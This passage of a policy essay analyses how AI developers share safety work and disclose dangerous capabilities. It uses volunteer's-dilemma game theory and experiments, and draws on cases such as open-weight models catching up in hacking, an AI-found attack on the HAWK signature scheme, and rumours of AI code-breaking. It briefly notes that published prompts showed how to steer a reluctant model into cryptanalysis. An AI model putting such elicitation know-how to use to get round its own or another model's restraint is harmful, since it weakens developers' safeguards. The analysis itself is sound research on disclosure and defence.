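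Lambert inferred from the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. But by the end of August, defenders had used Mythos Preview for almost five months and found thousands of flaws, so software was better protected when GLM-5.3 came out than it would have been in April. A quiet September would be expected whether openness was harmless or the delay had worked. After October's wave of disclosures, Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the upheaval ahead.

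### The open-weight lag and the forecasts

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the skill and on the day of measurement.

| Published | Source | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | about 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
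| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking | broadly unchanged since July |

The lag is shortest on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows daily until the next one. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Other major open models have been between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at release.

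Forecasts made in the spring were close to what happened. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security executive Alex Stamos told Platformer that open models would catch up in finding flaws in "something like six months", which pointed to early October, between the releases of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June, AISI's Andrew Strait put the lag at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI was more guarded in July, when it warned that it could not predict from its past measurements whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made, but open models did repeat it after about the usual delay.

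Six months is enough to repair many flaws, but far from all. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to fix a known flaw. If adversaries find a substitute after six months on average, defenders have a 74% chance of finishing a repair first under Commey's formula, even with no limit on the window. About a quarter of the repairs would come too late, even without counting the time needed to find the flaws.

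For some attackers, the delay is longer than these figures suggest. The largest open models need expensive hardware or a host willing to run them, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer took up to a year to match the frontier. Other attackers may prefer a substitute to the original because it is much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

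The lag also depends partly on developers' choices. If the leading companies published their weights as soon as they finished a model, there would be no lag. Moonshot lengthened it slightly when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, as Constantin reported. A closed developer that calls its restraint pointless because open models are only six months behind is therefore citing a delay that its restraint helps create.

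Restraint by one open-weight developer is worth less. Had Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights, attackers would have waited at most about ten weeks for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, or less if a comparable open model had come out sooner. Ten weeks is roughly the time a software company needs to fix one known flaw. But Z.ai could have delayed the release that long with little loss to itself, and without Moonshot's agreement, by extending its two weeks of testing with security partners.

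## Tasks that need only one developer: the volunteer's dilemma

One developer can pay for repairs to a shared software library, publish a method that makes models safer, build a test that every laboratory can use, or issue a public warning about a new capability. As the number of developers grows, more of them could do such a task, but each has more reason to leave it to the others.

### Diekmann's game

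In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) reduced the problem to a simple game. N players decide at the same time whether to act. Anyone who acts loses *c*. If at least one player acts, all N receive a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. A and B's choice about scanning the software library was this game with N = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

Like the library game, this game has equilibria in which exactly one player acts. There are N of them, one for each player who could act, but identical players who cannot communicate have no way to agree on one. Theorists therefore usually study the symmetric equilibrium, in which every player acts with the same probability *p*.

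A player who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who waits gets *b* unless the other N − 1 players all wait too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(N−1). Players choose at random only if both options are worth the same to them, so

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

This gives (1 − *p*)^(N−1) = *c*/*b*, and therefore

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is (1 − *p*)^N, or

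(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts rises with N. Suppose *c*/*b* = 0.25. In equilibrium, the chance that all the other players wait is then 25%, however many there are. If it were lower, everyone would prefer to wait, and if it were higher, everyone would prefer to act. The group fails if the remaining player waits too. A player waits 25% of the time in a pair and 88% of the time in a group of twelve, so the chance of failure rises from 6% to 22%. For the library, where *c*/*b* is one third, it rises from 11% with two developers to 25% with five.

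The players also gain nothing from each other's presence. Weesie and Franzen (1998) point out in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* that each receives *b* − *c* on average, which any player could guarantee by always acting. They add that the game theorist John Harsanyi's approach would have everyone act for this reason. The job would then certainly get done, but all but one of the players would have acted unnecessarily.

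### Larger groups in the laboratory

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people play for 20 rounds. Each player received 1 if someone acted and 0.2 if nobody did, and acting cost 0.2. A volunteer was worth 0.8 to each player, so *c*/*b* was 0.25. Individuals acted less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, whereas the theory predicts that they would do so more often.

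Goeree and colleagues explain this with quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and do so less often when the difference is large. Everyone also expects the others to choose in this noisy way. If acting is worth Δ more than waiting, a player acts with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−λΔ))

The parameter λ measures how sharply players respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 they are equally likely to act or not, and as λ grows they approach the ordinary equilibrium. *Application*, a later reanalysis of the same data, estimates λ at about 11.1. The table compares the ordinary equilibrium with the rates this fitted model produces. The chances that nobody acts are calculated as if players choose independently.

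| Players | Each acts, equilibrium | Each acts, fitted | Nobody acts, equilibrium | Nobody acts, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The fitted rates are smoothed estimates rather than observed frequencies. Noise pulls every rate towards 50%, which makes players act less often than in equilibrium in pairs but more often in groups of twelve. Across twelve players, even small individual increases noticeably raise the chance that at least one acts. With λ at 11.1, a player who is certain that someone else will act still acts about 10% of the time. As long as everyone acts at least that often, a very large group will almost always have a volunteer.

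Players differed from one another more than this model of noise allows, so Goeree and colleagues tried adding a personal taste for volunteering, or a dislike of doing a job that someone else has also done. What looks like noise in a company's decisions may likewise be a motive that outsiders cannot see. One developer may have an important customer who relies on the library, and another may employ an engineer who has long wanted to fix it.

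Large groups can do well without practice. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each decided once whether to volunteer. Having at least one volunteer was worth €10 to each group member, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. The table gives the share of people who volunteered and the share of groups with at least one volunteer, with the equilibrium prediction for groups in brackets.

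| Group size | People who volunteered, €5 | Groups with a volunteer, €5 | People who volunteered, €8 | Groups with a volunteer, €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 67% (65%) | 20% | 41% (28%) |
| 15 | 20% | 100% (52%) | 11% | 100% (21%) |
| 39 | 23% | 100% (51%) | 23% | 100% (20%) |
| About 100 | 21% | 100% (50%) | 18% | 100% (20%) |

The perfect record of the larger groups slightly overstates how reliably they produce a volunteer. There were only six groups of 15 at each cost, and only one group of each of the two largest sizes. If 11% of people volunteer, a group of 15 has a volunteer about 83% of the time, so six successes out of six involved some luck. Still, 83% is far above the predicted 21%.

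The success of groups of 15 or 100 is weak evidence about five AI developers. Group size seems to have a smaller effect when there are only a few players. In the Goeree data, the fitted chance that nobody acts hardly changes between two players and six. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) found no significant difference in success between groups of two and five identical players, although individuals acted 47% of the time in the smaller groups and 24% in the larger ones. These rates imply that nobody acts 28% of the time with two players and 25% with five. Increasing the number of developers from two to five may therefore make little difference if they all face the same costs and benefits.

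### Volunteers at work

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, tested the game on workers on an online job site who did not know they were in an experiment. They paid the workers €0.90 to rate 30 forum comments for hate speech, then told them that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30. If anyone volunteered, the whole team would receive a further €0.90. Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members.

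Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, with no significant difference between team sizes. The workers did respond to incentives. When the bonus depended only on their own work, 68% did the extra ratings, and when there was no bonus, 27% did. When asked how large their team was, 93% recalled the number correctly.

Workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that workers did not want to seem lazier than their teammates. If companies respond similarly, one developer's visible contribution could encourage others to contribute rather than give them an excuse not to. However, the experimenters did not vary these beliefs, so workers who were willing to volunteer may have assumed that others were too.

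The purpose of the work may also matter. In a follow-up with 338 people, the experimenters told some that researchers would use the extra ratings and others that nobody would. Among those told the ratings would go unused, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30. Among those told the ratings would be used, the rates were 73% and 64%, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. This is only weak evidence that purpose removes the effect of group size, because volunteering fell in the larger teams in both cases.

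### When players have different costs

Developers differ in what a repair would cost them and how much they would gain from it. In theory, this can have the perverse result that the player with the lower cost acts less often. Suppose two people can each bring about a benefit of 0.80, one at a cost of 0.20 and the other at a cost of 0.60. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability of acting has to make the *other* player indifferent between acting and waiting. The low-cost player is willing to wait only if the other player usually acts, so the low-cost player acts 25% of the time and the high-cost player 75%. *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009) illustrates this with an example of Diekmann's, in which three bystanders see someone drowning and, in equilibrium, the two who cannot swim attempt the rescue.

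Students did not behave this way when Healy and Pate tested the same costs and benefits. When both members of a pair knew each other's costs, the low-cost player acted 92% of the time and the high-cost player 16%. The table gives each pair's results, assuming the two players chose independently.

| Costs in the pair | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.20 | 24% | 50% | 26% |
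| One 0.20, one 0.60 | 7% | 79% | 14% |
| Both 0.60 | 40% | 47% | 14% |

The unequal pair fails less often than the pair in which both players would lose little by acting. A visible difference between the players makes it obvious who should act, and this helps more than having a second player who would lose little by volunteering.

A small difference in cost can be enough to settle who volunteers. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiment, one player stole 50 units from each of two or five others, and any victim could pay to recover everybody's money. In the unequal groups, this cost one victim 25 units and the others 35. The low-cost victim acted 88% of the time in groups of two victims and 73% in groups of five, and the others almost always left it to that victim. In the last five of the 15 rounds, the rates were 90% and 84%, so the larger groups mainly needed time to learn. Przepiorka and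 Diekmann leave open whether the lower cost worked as an incentive or just as a signal of who should act.

Players in these experiments were told who had the advantage, or at least that someone did. AI developers can see which competitor has the best model and the most money, but not how much each would gain from a repair. For such cases, Hillenbrand and colleagues use a model by Jeroen Weesie in which players know only their own ratio of cost to benefit. A player acts if this ratio is no higher than the chance that nobody else will act, so those with low ratios act and the rest wait.

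Suppose each player's ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that nobody acts is shown below, alongside the chance for identical players with a ratio of 0.5.

| Players | Ratios differ and are private | All ratios are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |
| 10 | 14% | 46% |

The average ratio is the same in both columns, but where ratios differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the job at little cost. This agrees with Varian's result that a system needing only one willing person becomes more reliable as the group grows. The improvement depends on some players having very low costs. If everyone's cost were at least, say, 40% of the benefit, the chance of failure in a very large group would be about 40%.

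### Sharing the bill

Developers could also split the cost among those willing to act. In Weesie and Franzen's version of the game, each of *m* volunteers bears *c*/*m*. When *c*/*b* is 0.25, sharing reduces the equilibrium chance of failure from 6% to 2% in a pair, and from 25% to about 10% in a very large group. Some chance of failure remains because a lone volunteer still bears the full cost. Larger groups also still fail more often than smaller ones. Bergstrom (2012) reaches the same conclusion in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* for groups that select one of their volunteers to do the job and bear its cost.

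Weesie and Franzen then mailed a questionnaire to students in Bern and analysed 465 replies. A volunteer was worth 100 points to everyone in the group, and the cost was 40 or 80 points. The table shows the chance, calculated from the students' answers, that a group has at least one volunteer. The equilibrium prediction is in brackets.

| Group size | Cost 40, each pays in full | Cost 40, shared | Cost 80, each pays in full | Cost 80, shared |
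|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% (84%) | 88% (94%) | 38% (36%) | 78% (55%) |
| 4 | 67% (70%) | 88% (87%) | 55% (25%) | 68% (43%) |
| 8 | 89% (64%) | 86% (83%) | 73% (22%) | 94% (39%) |

Sharing helped most in pairs with a high cost, where it doubled the chance of success. It made no difference in groups of eight with a low cost, because these groups rarely lacked a volunteer even without it. Each student answered only once, and each condition had about 40 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

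Volunteers who work together may also reduce the total cost, not just share it. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) assumes that the cost of volunteering falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. If that cost is low enough to begin with, adding players can raise the equilibrium probability that the job gets done. Several developers who pooled their test results on a safety method might save one another work.

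Sharing the cost matters even more when the job is too expensive for any developer to do alone. Suppose a safety test would cost 5 to build and be worth 3 to each of five developers. It would be worth 15 to the group, but no developer would build it alone, so this is not a volunteer's dilemma. If two developers split the cost, each pays 2.5 and gains 0.5 overall. The task then needs two willing developers, and each must trust the other to pay.

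### Waiting for someone else

The basic game gives players one chance to act, but developers can wait to see whether another one acts. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, model this as a war of attrition, in which everyone is worse off until somebody gives in and does the job. If players know one another's payoffs and the game has an end date, then in equilibrium one particular player acts immediately.

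Suppose developers A and B will both use a library for another 24 months. The effort of repairing it would cancel out A's gain from two months with a repaired library, or B's gain from six. B would therefore not repair it after month 18, and A would not after month 22. If the library is still broken at month 18, A knows that B will never repair it, so A repairs it then. B can foresee this, so B will not act in the six months before, because waiting less than six months is better for B than doing the repair. A can foresee that too, so A would act at month 12. Repeating this reasoning shows that A would act at month 6, and then that A would act immediately.

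Other things being equal, the player who acts is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one who will use the result for longest. The others' opinion of who would do the job best usually makes no difference. That changes if a player cares so much about how the job is done that it would rather do it itself than let someone else. For example, a developer might build a shared safety test early to keep a competitor's design from becoming the standard. Developers would then race to act rather than wait.

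This reasoning fails if A does not know B's costs. According to Bilodeau and Slivinski, Bliss and Nalebuff showed that players with private costs wait longer the higher their costs are. The player with the lowest costs still acts first, but only after a delay. With a flaw in widely used software, attackers can find the flaw themselves during that delay, and most of the people they harm will not be developers.

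People in experiments often wait until the last moment to volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker describes a study by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups found one, but in around two thirds of these cases the volunteer acted only in the final moments. A published deadline might make developers act around then, but for many flaws the only deadline is the date on which someone exploits them, which is unknown.

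Some people prefer not to wait at all. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) describes an experiment in which every member of a group except one received $10. Those who received it had 30 seconds to volunteer to give up $1 or $4 so that the remaining member would end up with as much as the volunteer. Only the first volunteer paid. In some sessions, the experimenters later named those who had paid.

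| | $1, anonymous | $1, named | $4, anonymous | $4, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to be the one who helps | 22% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Help only if nobody else will | 38% | 29% | 15% | 23% |
| Would not help even if alone | 21% | 17% | 40% | 42% |

Another 12% to 19% of participants, depending on the session type, volunteered at some point in between. The published shares for the anonymous $4 sessions add up to only 82%, probably because the 15% listed as helping only if nobody else did is a misprint. The paper's own method gives about 33%. Recognition seems to have made people more eager when helping was cheap, but the difference at $4 is within the margin of error. Bergstrom and colleagues think that eager volunteers explain the success of projects such as Wikipedia and the Linux operating system, to which more than 12,000 programmers have contributed without pay. If 15% of possible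 contributors are eager, a group of 30 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. A group of five has a 44% chance of including none, so a handful of AI companies cannot count on having an eager volunteer.

### A few unequal developers

For a task such as repairing a software library, the experiments suggest that the developer with the clearest advantage will do the work and the others will probably leave it to that developer. That developer may have the best model for finding flaws, sell the most products that depend on the library, or both. Anthropic had the first of these advantages when it paid for repairs through Project Glasswing, though publicity and goodwill may also have motivated it.

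The developer with the most to gain from a repair may also be the one best able to avoid making it publicly, because it can fix its own copy of the library and keep the fix private. A public repair is then worth much less to it, and the others might keep waiting for a volunteer that now has little reason to act. For the same reason, a company's past public repairs are a poor guide to whether it will make the next one.

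Long waits are most likely when several developers have similar advantages, none knows the others' costs, and the harm from delay falls mainly on outsiders. If a repair costs the developer who makes it 1, and is worth 1,000 to hospitals but only 0.5 to each developer, no developer will volunteer, however many there are, unless one wants the credit or feels morally obliged to act.

Publishing a safety method differs from repairing a library because how much the publisher loses may depend on the number of competitors. Suppose the method is worth 2 to each developer once it is public, but the one that publishes it loses 0.2 in competitive advantage for every rival that can now use it. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that nobody publishes is 1% with two developers, 32% with five and 89% with ten. With eleven, the publisher loses as much as it gains. Additional developers may therefore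 reduce the supply of repairs only slightly but greatly reduce the supply of methods that give their owners an advantage. A developer that is falling behind in the market anyway, or that earns its money from something other than models, has less to lose by publishing.

The opposite failure is that several developers do the same job. This is most likely when many are willing to do it and they work in secret, as they might when looking for flaws they want to hide from attackers. In Kopányi-Peuker's low-cost group of 103 people, about 22 paid €5 each when one payment would have been enough, but the group still earned 90% of the maximum possible. Groups of three earned only 61% at the lower cost and 34% at the higher one, mostly because so many of these groups had no volunteer. When a benefit reaches many people, providing it several times loses much less than not providing it at all.

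Some duplication is useful. Two teams that test a safety method independently can catch each other's mistakes. Two models that scan the same library may find different flaws, in which case the second scan adds protection and repair follows a better-shot rule. But if both scans find the same flaws, the second developer has wasted its money, and the library's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have twice as many reports to read.

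## Disclosing what a model can do

A public warning about a new capability is another task that one developer can do for everyone. But unlike most software repairs, a warning can do harm by itself. Suppose five developers have each discovered that their models can break a widely used cipher, but kept it secret. If even one of them speaks up, banks can start replacing the cipher, but criminals also learn that it is breakable, and perhaps how.

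Let dᵢ be 1 if developer i discloses what it knows and 0 if it stays silent. Then

warning = max dᵢ
secrecy = min(1 − dᵢ)

Only one developer needs to warn others about a dangerous capability, so warning follows a best-shot rule. Secrecy follows a weakest-link rule because a single leak is enough to end it. Warning and secrecy would be incompatible if disclosure were all or nothing, but in practice a developer can choose how much to disclose and to whom.

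### Four kinds of disclosure

When a developer publishes a usable method, such as working code, attackers and defenders get it at the same time. One publication is enough to make the method available, and nobody can recall it, so publishing has the same structure as an open-weight release.

A developer can also announce that something is possible without explaining how. If rivals believe even one such announcement, they can spend money on the problem with less fear of wasting it.

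A developer can share more detail with fewer people by warning those who can defend themselves, such as a program's maintainers. One warning can be enough to start the repair, but the details then stay secret only if even the least discreet recipient keeps them secret. The same is true of a model's weights when a developer sends them to approved users.

The most restricted kind of disclosure is a private report to a government or another coordinator. One report is enough if the recipient can act on it or pass on the warning. But a government needs a report from every developer to know what each one's models can do, and a report from the leading developer to know the highest capability anywhere.

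| Kind of disclosure | What the benefit requires | What ends the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a usable method | One publication | The publication itself |
| Announcing that something is possible | One announcement that people believe | The announcement reveals that a method exists, but not the method |
| Warning defenders | One warning, then repairs by everyone affected | One leak by any recipient |
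| Reporting privately | One report for a single danger, every developer's report for an overview | One leak by any official with access |

To compare these options, suppose attackers would find a weakness after 24 months on average if they knew nothing about it, 12 months if they knew it existed, and one month if someone published the method. A defender who knows what to repair needs six months on average. With exponential waiting times, as in Commey's model of early access, a defender who has heard the warning finishes first with these probabilities:

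| Disclosure | Attackers' average wait | Defender finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 24 months | 80% |
| Public announcement | 12 months | 67% |
| Published method | 1 month | 14% |

A private warning protects only the defenders it reaches. In this example, if it reaches fewer than 83% of them, a public announcement that tells defenders what to do protects more of them. Private warnings therefore suit systems that a few maintainers control, but a weakness that millions of organisations must fix themselves eventually requires a public warning.

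### Chain reactions, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. If each split released more than one new neutron, they might start a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. On 2 February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested keeping such findings out of the journals, because he feared what certain governments would do with them.

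Joliot's group reported in *Nature* in March that splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues had similar results and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. When they urged the French to withhold further results, Joliot's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since the American press had already heard of related experiments. The Americans then let the journal publish their papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but supported the right conclusion.

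Two days later, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German military that nuclear physics might yield an explosive far more powerful than existing ones. In Britain, the French results led the physicist George Thomson to approach his government. The same papers had alerted both sides that a bomb was probably possible, but they did not provide a usable method. Building one still required years of work and a large industry.

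Szilard had persuaded most of the physicists he needed to agree to secrecy, but Joliot's laboratory refused, and that was enough to defeat the plan. Joliot's group judged the value of secrecy differently, as in the unilateralist's curse, and doubted that others would keep silent. They did not want to arm Germany.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged for journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to postpone publication if the results looked dangerous. The scheme was voluntary, but fewer laboratories outside Germany were still free to publish, and the war had given most of them a common interest.

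Withholding a specific result could still help after the general idea was public. In 1940 Szilard persuaded his colleagues to withhold their finding that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. A German measurement of the absorption in 1941 came out too high, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the error delayed the project.

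In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on uranium fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A group that wants to hide a discovery may therefore need to keep publishing ordinary work in the same field.

### HAWK and 1024-bit RSA

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. It was a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, for signatures that would withstand quantum computers. An international team designed it, including researchers from Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

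Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a much better attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. It cuts the expected work of breaking the smallest version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, but larger versions remain impractical to break.

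Anthropic used three of the four kinds of disclosure in turn. In June it warned HAWK's designers. It also gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code and notified NIST's public mailing list. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming the attack.

This is an easy case. One volunteer was enough, and even publishing a usable method did little harm because nobody had deployed HAWK. The private warning in June had also reached everyone who could repair or withdraw the design.

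But Anthropic also said that the HAWK attack cost about $100,000 and that the researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For a second result, an attack on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES, it published the researcher's prompts and some of the model's reasoning. Other developers could learn from this that such research was worth attempting, and how to prompt a model that doesn't readily attempt it. Any harm from that knowledge would come from attacks on other ciphers.

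Google DeepMind's results of November 2026 concern RSA, an encryption system that people have used. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make a key. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures with 1024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

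No designer could withdraw 1024-bit RSA overnight, because every organisation that still relies on it must replace its own keys. But the remedy was already familiar, since standards bodies had told users to adopt longer keys more than a decade earlier. A public announcement gives organisations that have delayed a new reason to act. Attackers also learn from it that the remaining old keys are easier to break, so the total harm is the sum of the harms from each organisation that fails to upgrade.

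| | HAWK | 1024-bit RSA |
|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes, in older systems |
| Who had to act? | The designers | Every owner of an old key |
| Remedy | Withdraw or redesign | Switch to longer keys |

### Weaknesses in encryption that people rely on

In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. A milder form of that problem soon arose. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings privately to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

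The government had issued a public warning three days earlier. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that, according to the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

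Because a replacement already existed, the government could tell defenders what to do without revealing the weakness to attackers. The NSA listed several methods to remove in its guidance and did not say that anyone had weakened them. A long list gives attackers fewer clues than a single name. This approach would not work if the only remedy were a repair that revealed the flaw, as software patches often do.

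The main difficulty is time. An executive order signed in June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted messages to read later, and no upgrade can protect messages they already have.

The secret may not last that long. Suppose five other groups each have an independent 20% chance per year of finding a particular weakness. The chance that none of them finds it within three years is about 4%. Two companies found weaknesses separately, whether or not they were the same ones, which suggests that others could too. Private reporting allows time for the transition, but one company cannot guarantee enough time by staying silent.

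### When a warning needs corroboration

A warning is useful only if its recipients believe it. Suppose 5% of rumoured breaks of a cipher are real, and an informed source confirms 90% of the real ones but also 10% of the false ones. The chance that a break is real is then 32% after one confirmation, 81% after two independent confirmations, and 97% after three. A bank that will replace the cipher only if that chance exceeds 50% needs two confirmations.

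The warning then follows a threshold rule rather than a best-shot rule, and works if at least *k* developers speak up (here, *k* = 2). If five developers know of the break and each has an independent 30% chance of speaking, there is an 83% chance that at least one does but only a 47% chance that at least two do. In the volunteer's dilemma, a developer stays silent because another may speak. Under a threshold, it may also stay silent because it expects nobody else to speak, in which case it would bear the consequences of giving a warning that everyone ignores.

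Attackers can act on weaker evidence than defenders. Looking into a rumour may take a well-funded group little effort, whereas replacing a cipher can take an organisation years. A vague or disputed disclosure can therefore prompt attackers to start searching without convincing defenders to start upgrading.

In late November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had important results on code-breaking, citing several reliable sources. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes how Elon Musk and others spread the story until it became a rumour that AI could factor large numbers. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on 30 November the German cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken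 2048-bit RSA.

Aaronson was broadly right that unpublished results existed, but the version that spread was more specific and had no public evidence behind it. Repetition made it seem better supported than it was, because five people repeating the same source provide only one confirmation. The episode also suggests that a secret's existence is harder to protect than its content, since the rumours spread while the companies' methods stayed private.

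A developer can remove the need for corroboration by publishing a demonstration that anyone can check, as Anthropic did with HAWK. But the most convincing demonstrations are also the most useful to attackers. Some results are also hard to check even with full details. For example, the model found its attack on weakened AES in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

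A developer can have outside reviewers confirm a result without first publishing it. In November, cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such claims (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). On 16 November, Anthropic had sent several of the group's members results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published two weeks later, the group judged the main attack important in theory but far beyond practical reach, and recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

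Independent reviewers' judgement is more credible than a developer's own, because a company that announces a dramatic capability may be advertising, and one that calls a weakness harmless may be protecting itself. However, each additional reviewer could leak what they learn.

Even so, the public received confusing messages. On Monday, 30 November, Anthropic described a theoretical attack on the new standards. On Wednesday, the government urged everyone to adopt those standards sooner because of weaknesses in older systems. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared as investors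 tried to interpret the warnings. The companies and the government coordinated their statements of 5 December partly to avoid a repeat.

### Coordinators and confidential sharing

The security industry has long handled newly found software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells the maintainer or an intermediary, and the details become public after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Some proposals would extend this practice to dual-use capabilities of AI models, meaning those useful for both attack and defence. Developers and outside researchers would report a worrying capability to a central coordinator, probably in government. The coordinator would check it and, before it became public, alert the agencies and companies able to prepare.

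A coordinator can combine reports that would be unconvincing separately. If two developers each report that their models can weaken the same cipher, the coordinator can treat the reports as independent confirmations, although neither developer knows about the other's report. It can also prevent several developers from warning the same maintainers repeatedly. But one organisation then holds many dangerous secrets, and a theft from it could reveal all of them.

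AI capabilities also differ from software flaws in ways that make the disclosure model harder to apply. A maintainer can usually patch a software flaw, but no comparable fix would protect people from an AI model that helps others make pathogens. Defenders might need years to improve screening and vaccines, so the fixed 90-day deadline common for software would make little sense.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader scheme in which developers also report to one another. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see evidence of dangerous capabilities, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as training methods and plans for new models.

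Under a reciprocal scheme for sharing information, only developers that contribute information would receive any. This turns a public good into a benefit for members, which gives developers a reason not to free-ride. But when one reckless developer can harm everyone, excluding it from safety information may be a mistake. The developer that refuses to join may be the one that most needs to know how its competitors discovered or contained a danger. Reciprocity is therefore better suited to information that helps recipients compete than to urgent safety warnings.

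Sharing results may also spur rivals. Competitors who read that a model can now carry out a difficult attack learn that the capability is within reach. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, knowing rivals' capabilities often made a disaster more likely. Kolt and colleagues concede that the line between capability and safety information is unclear, since information about a new alignment technique can be both.

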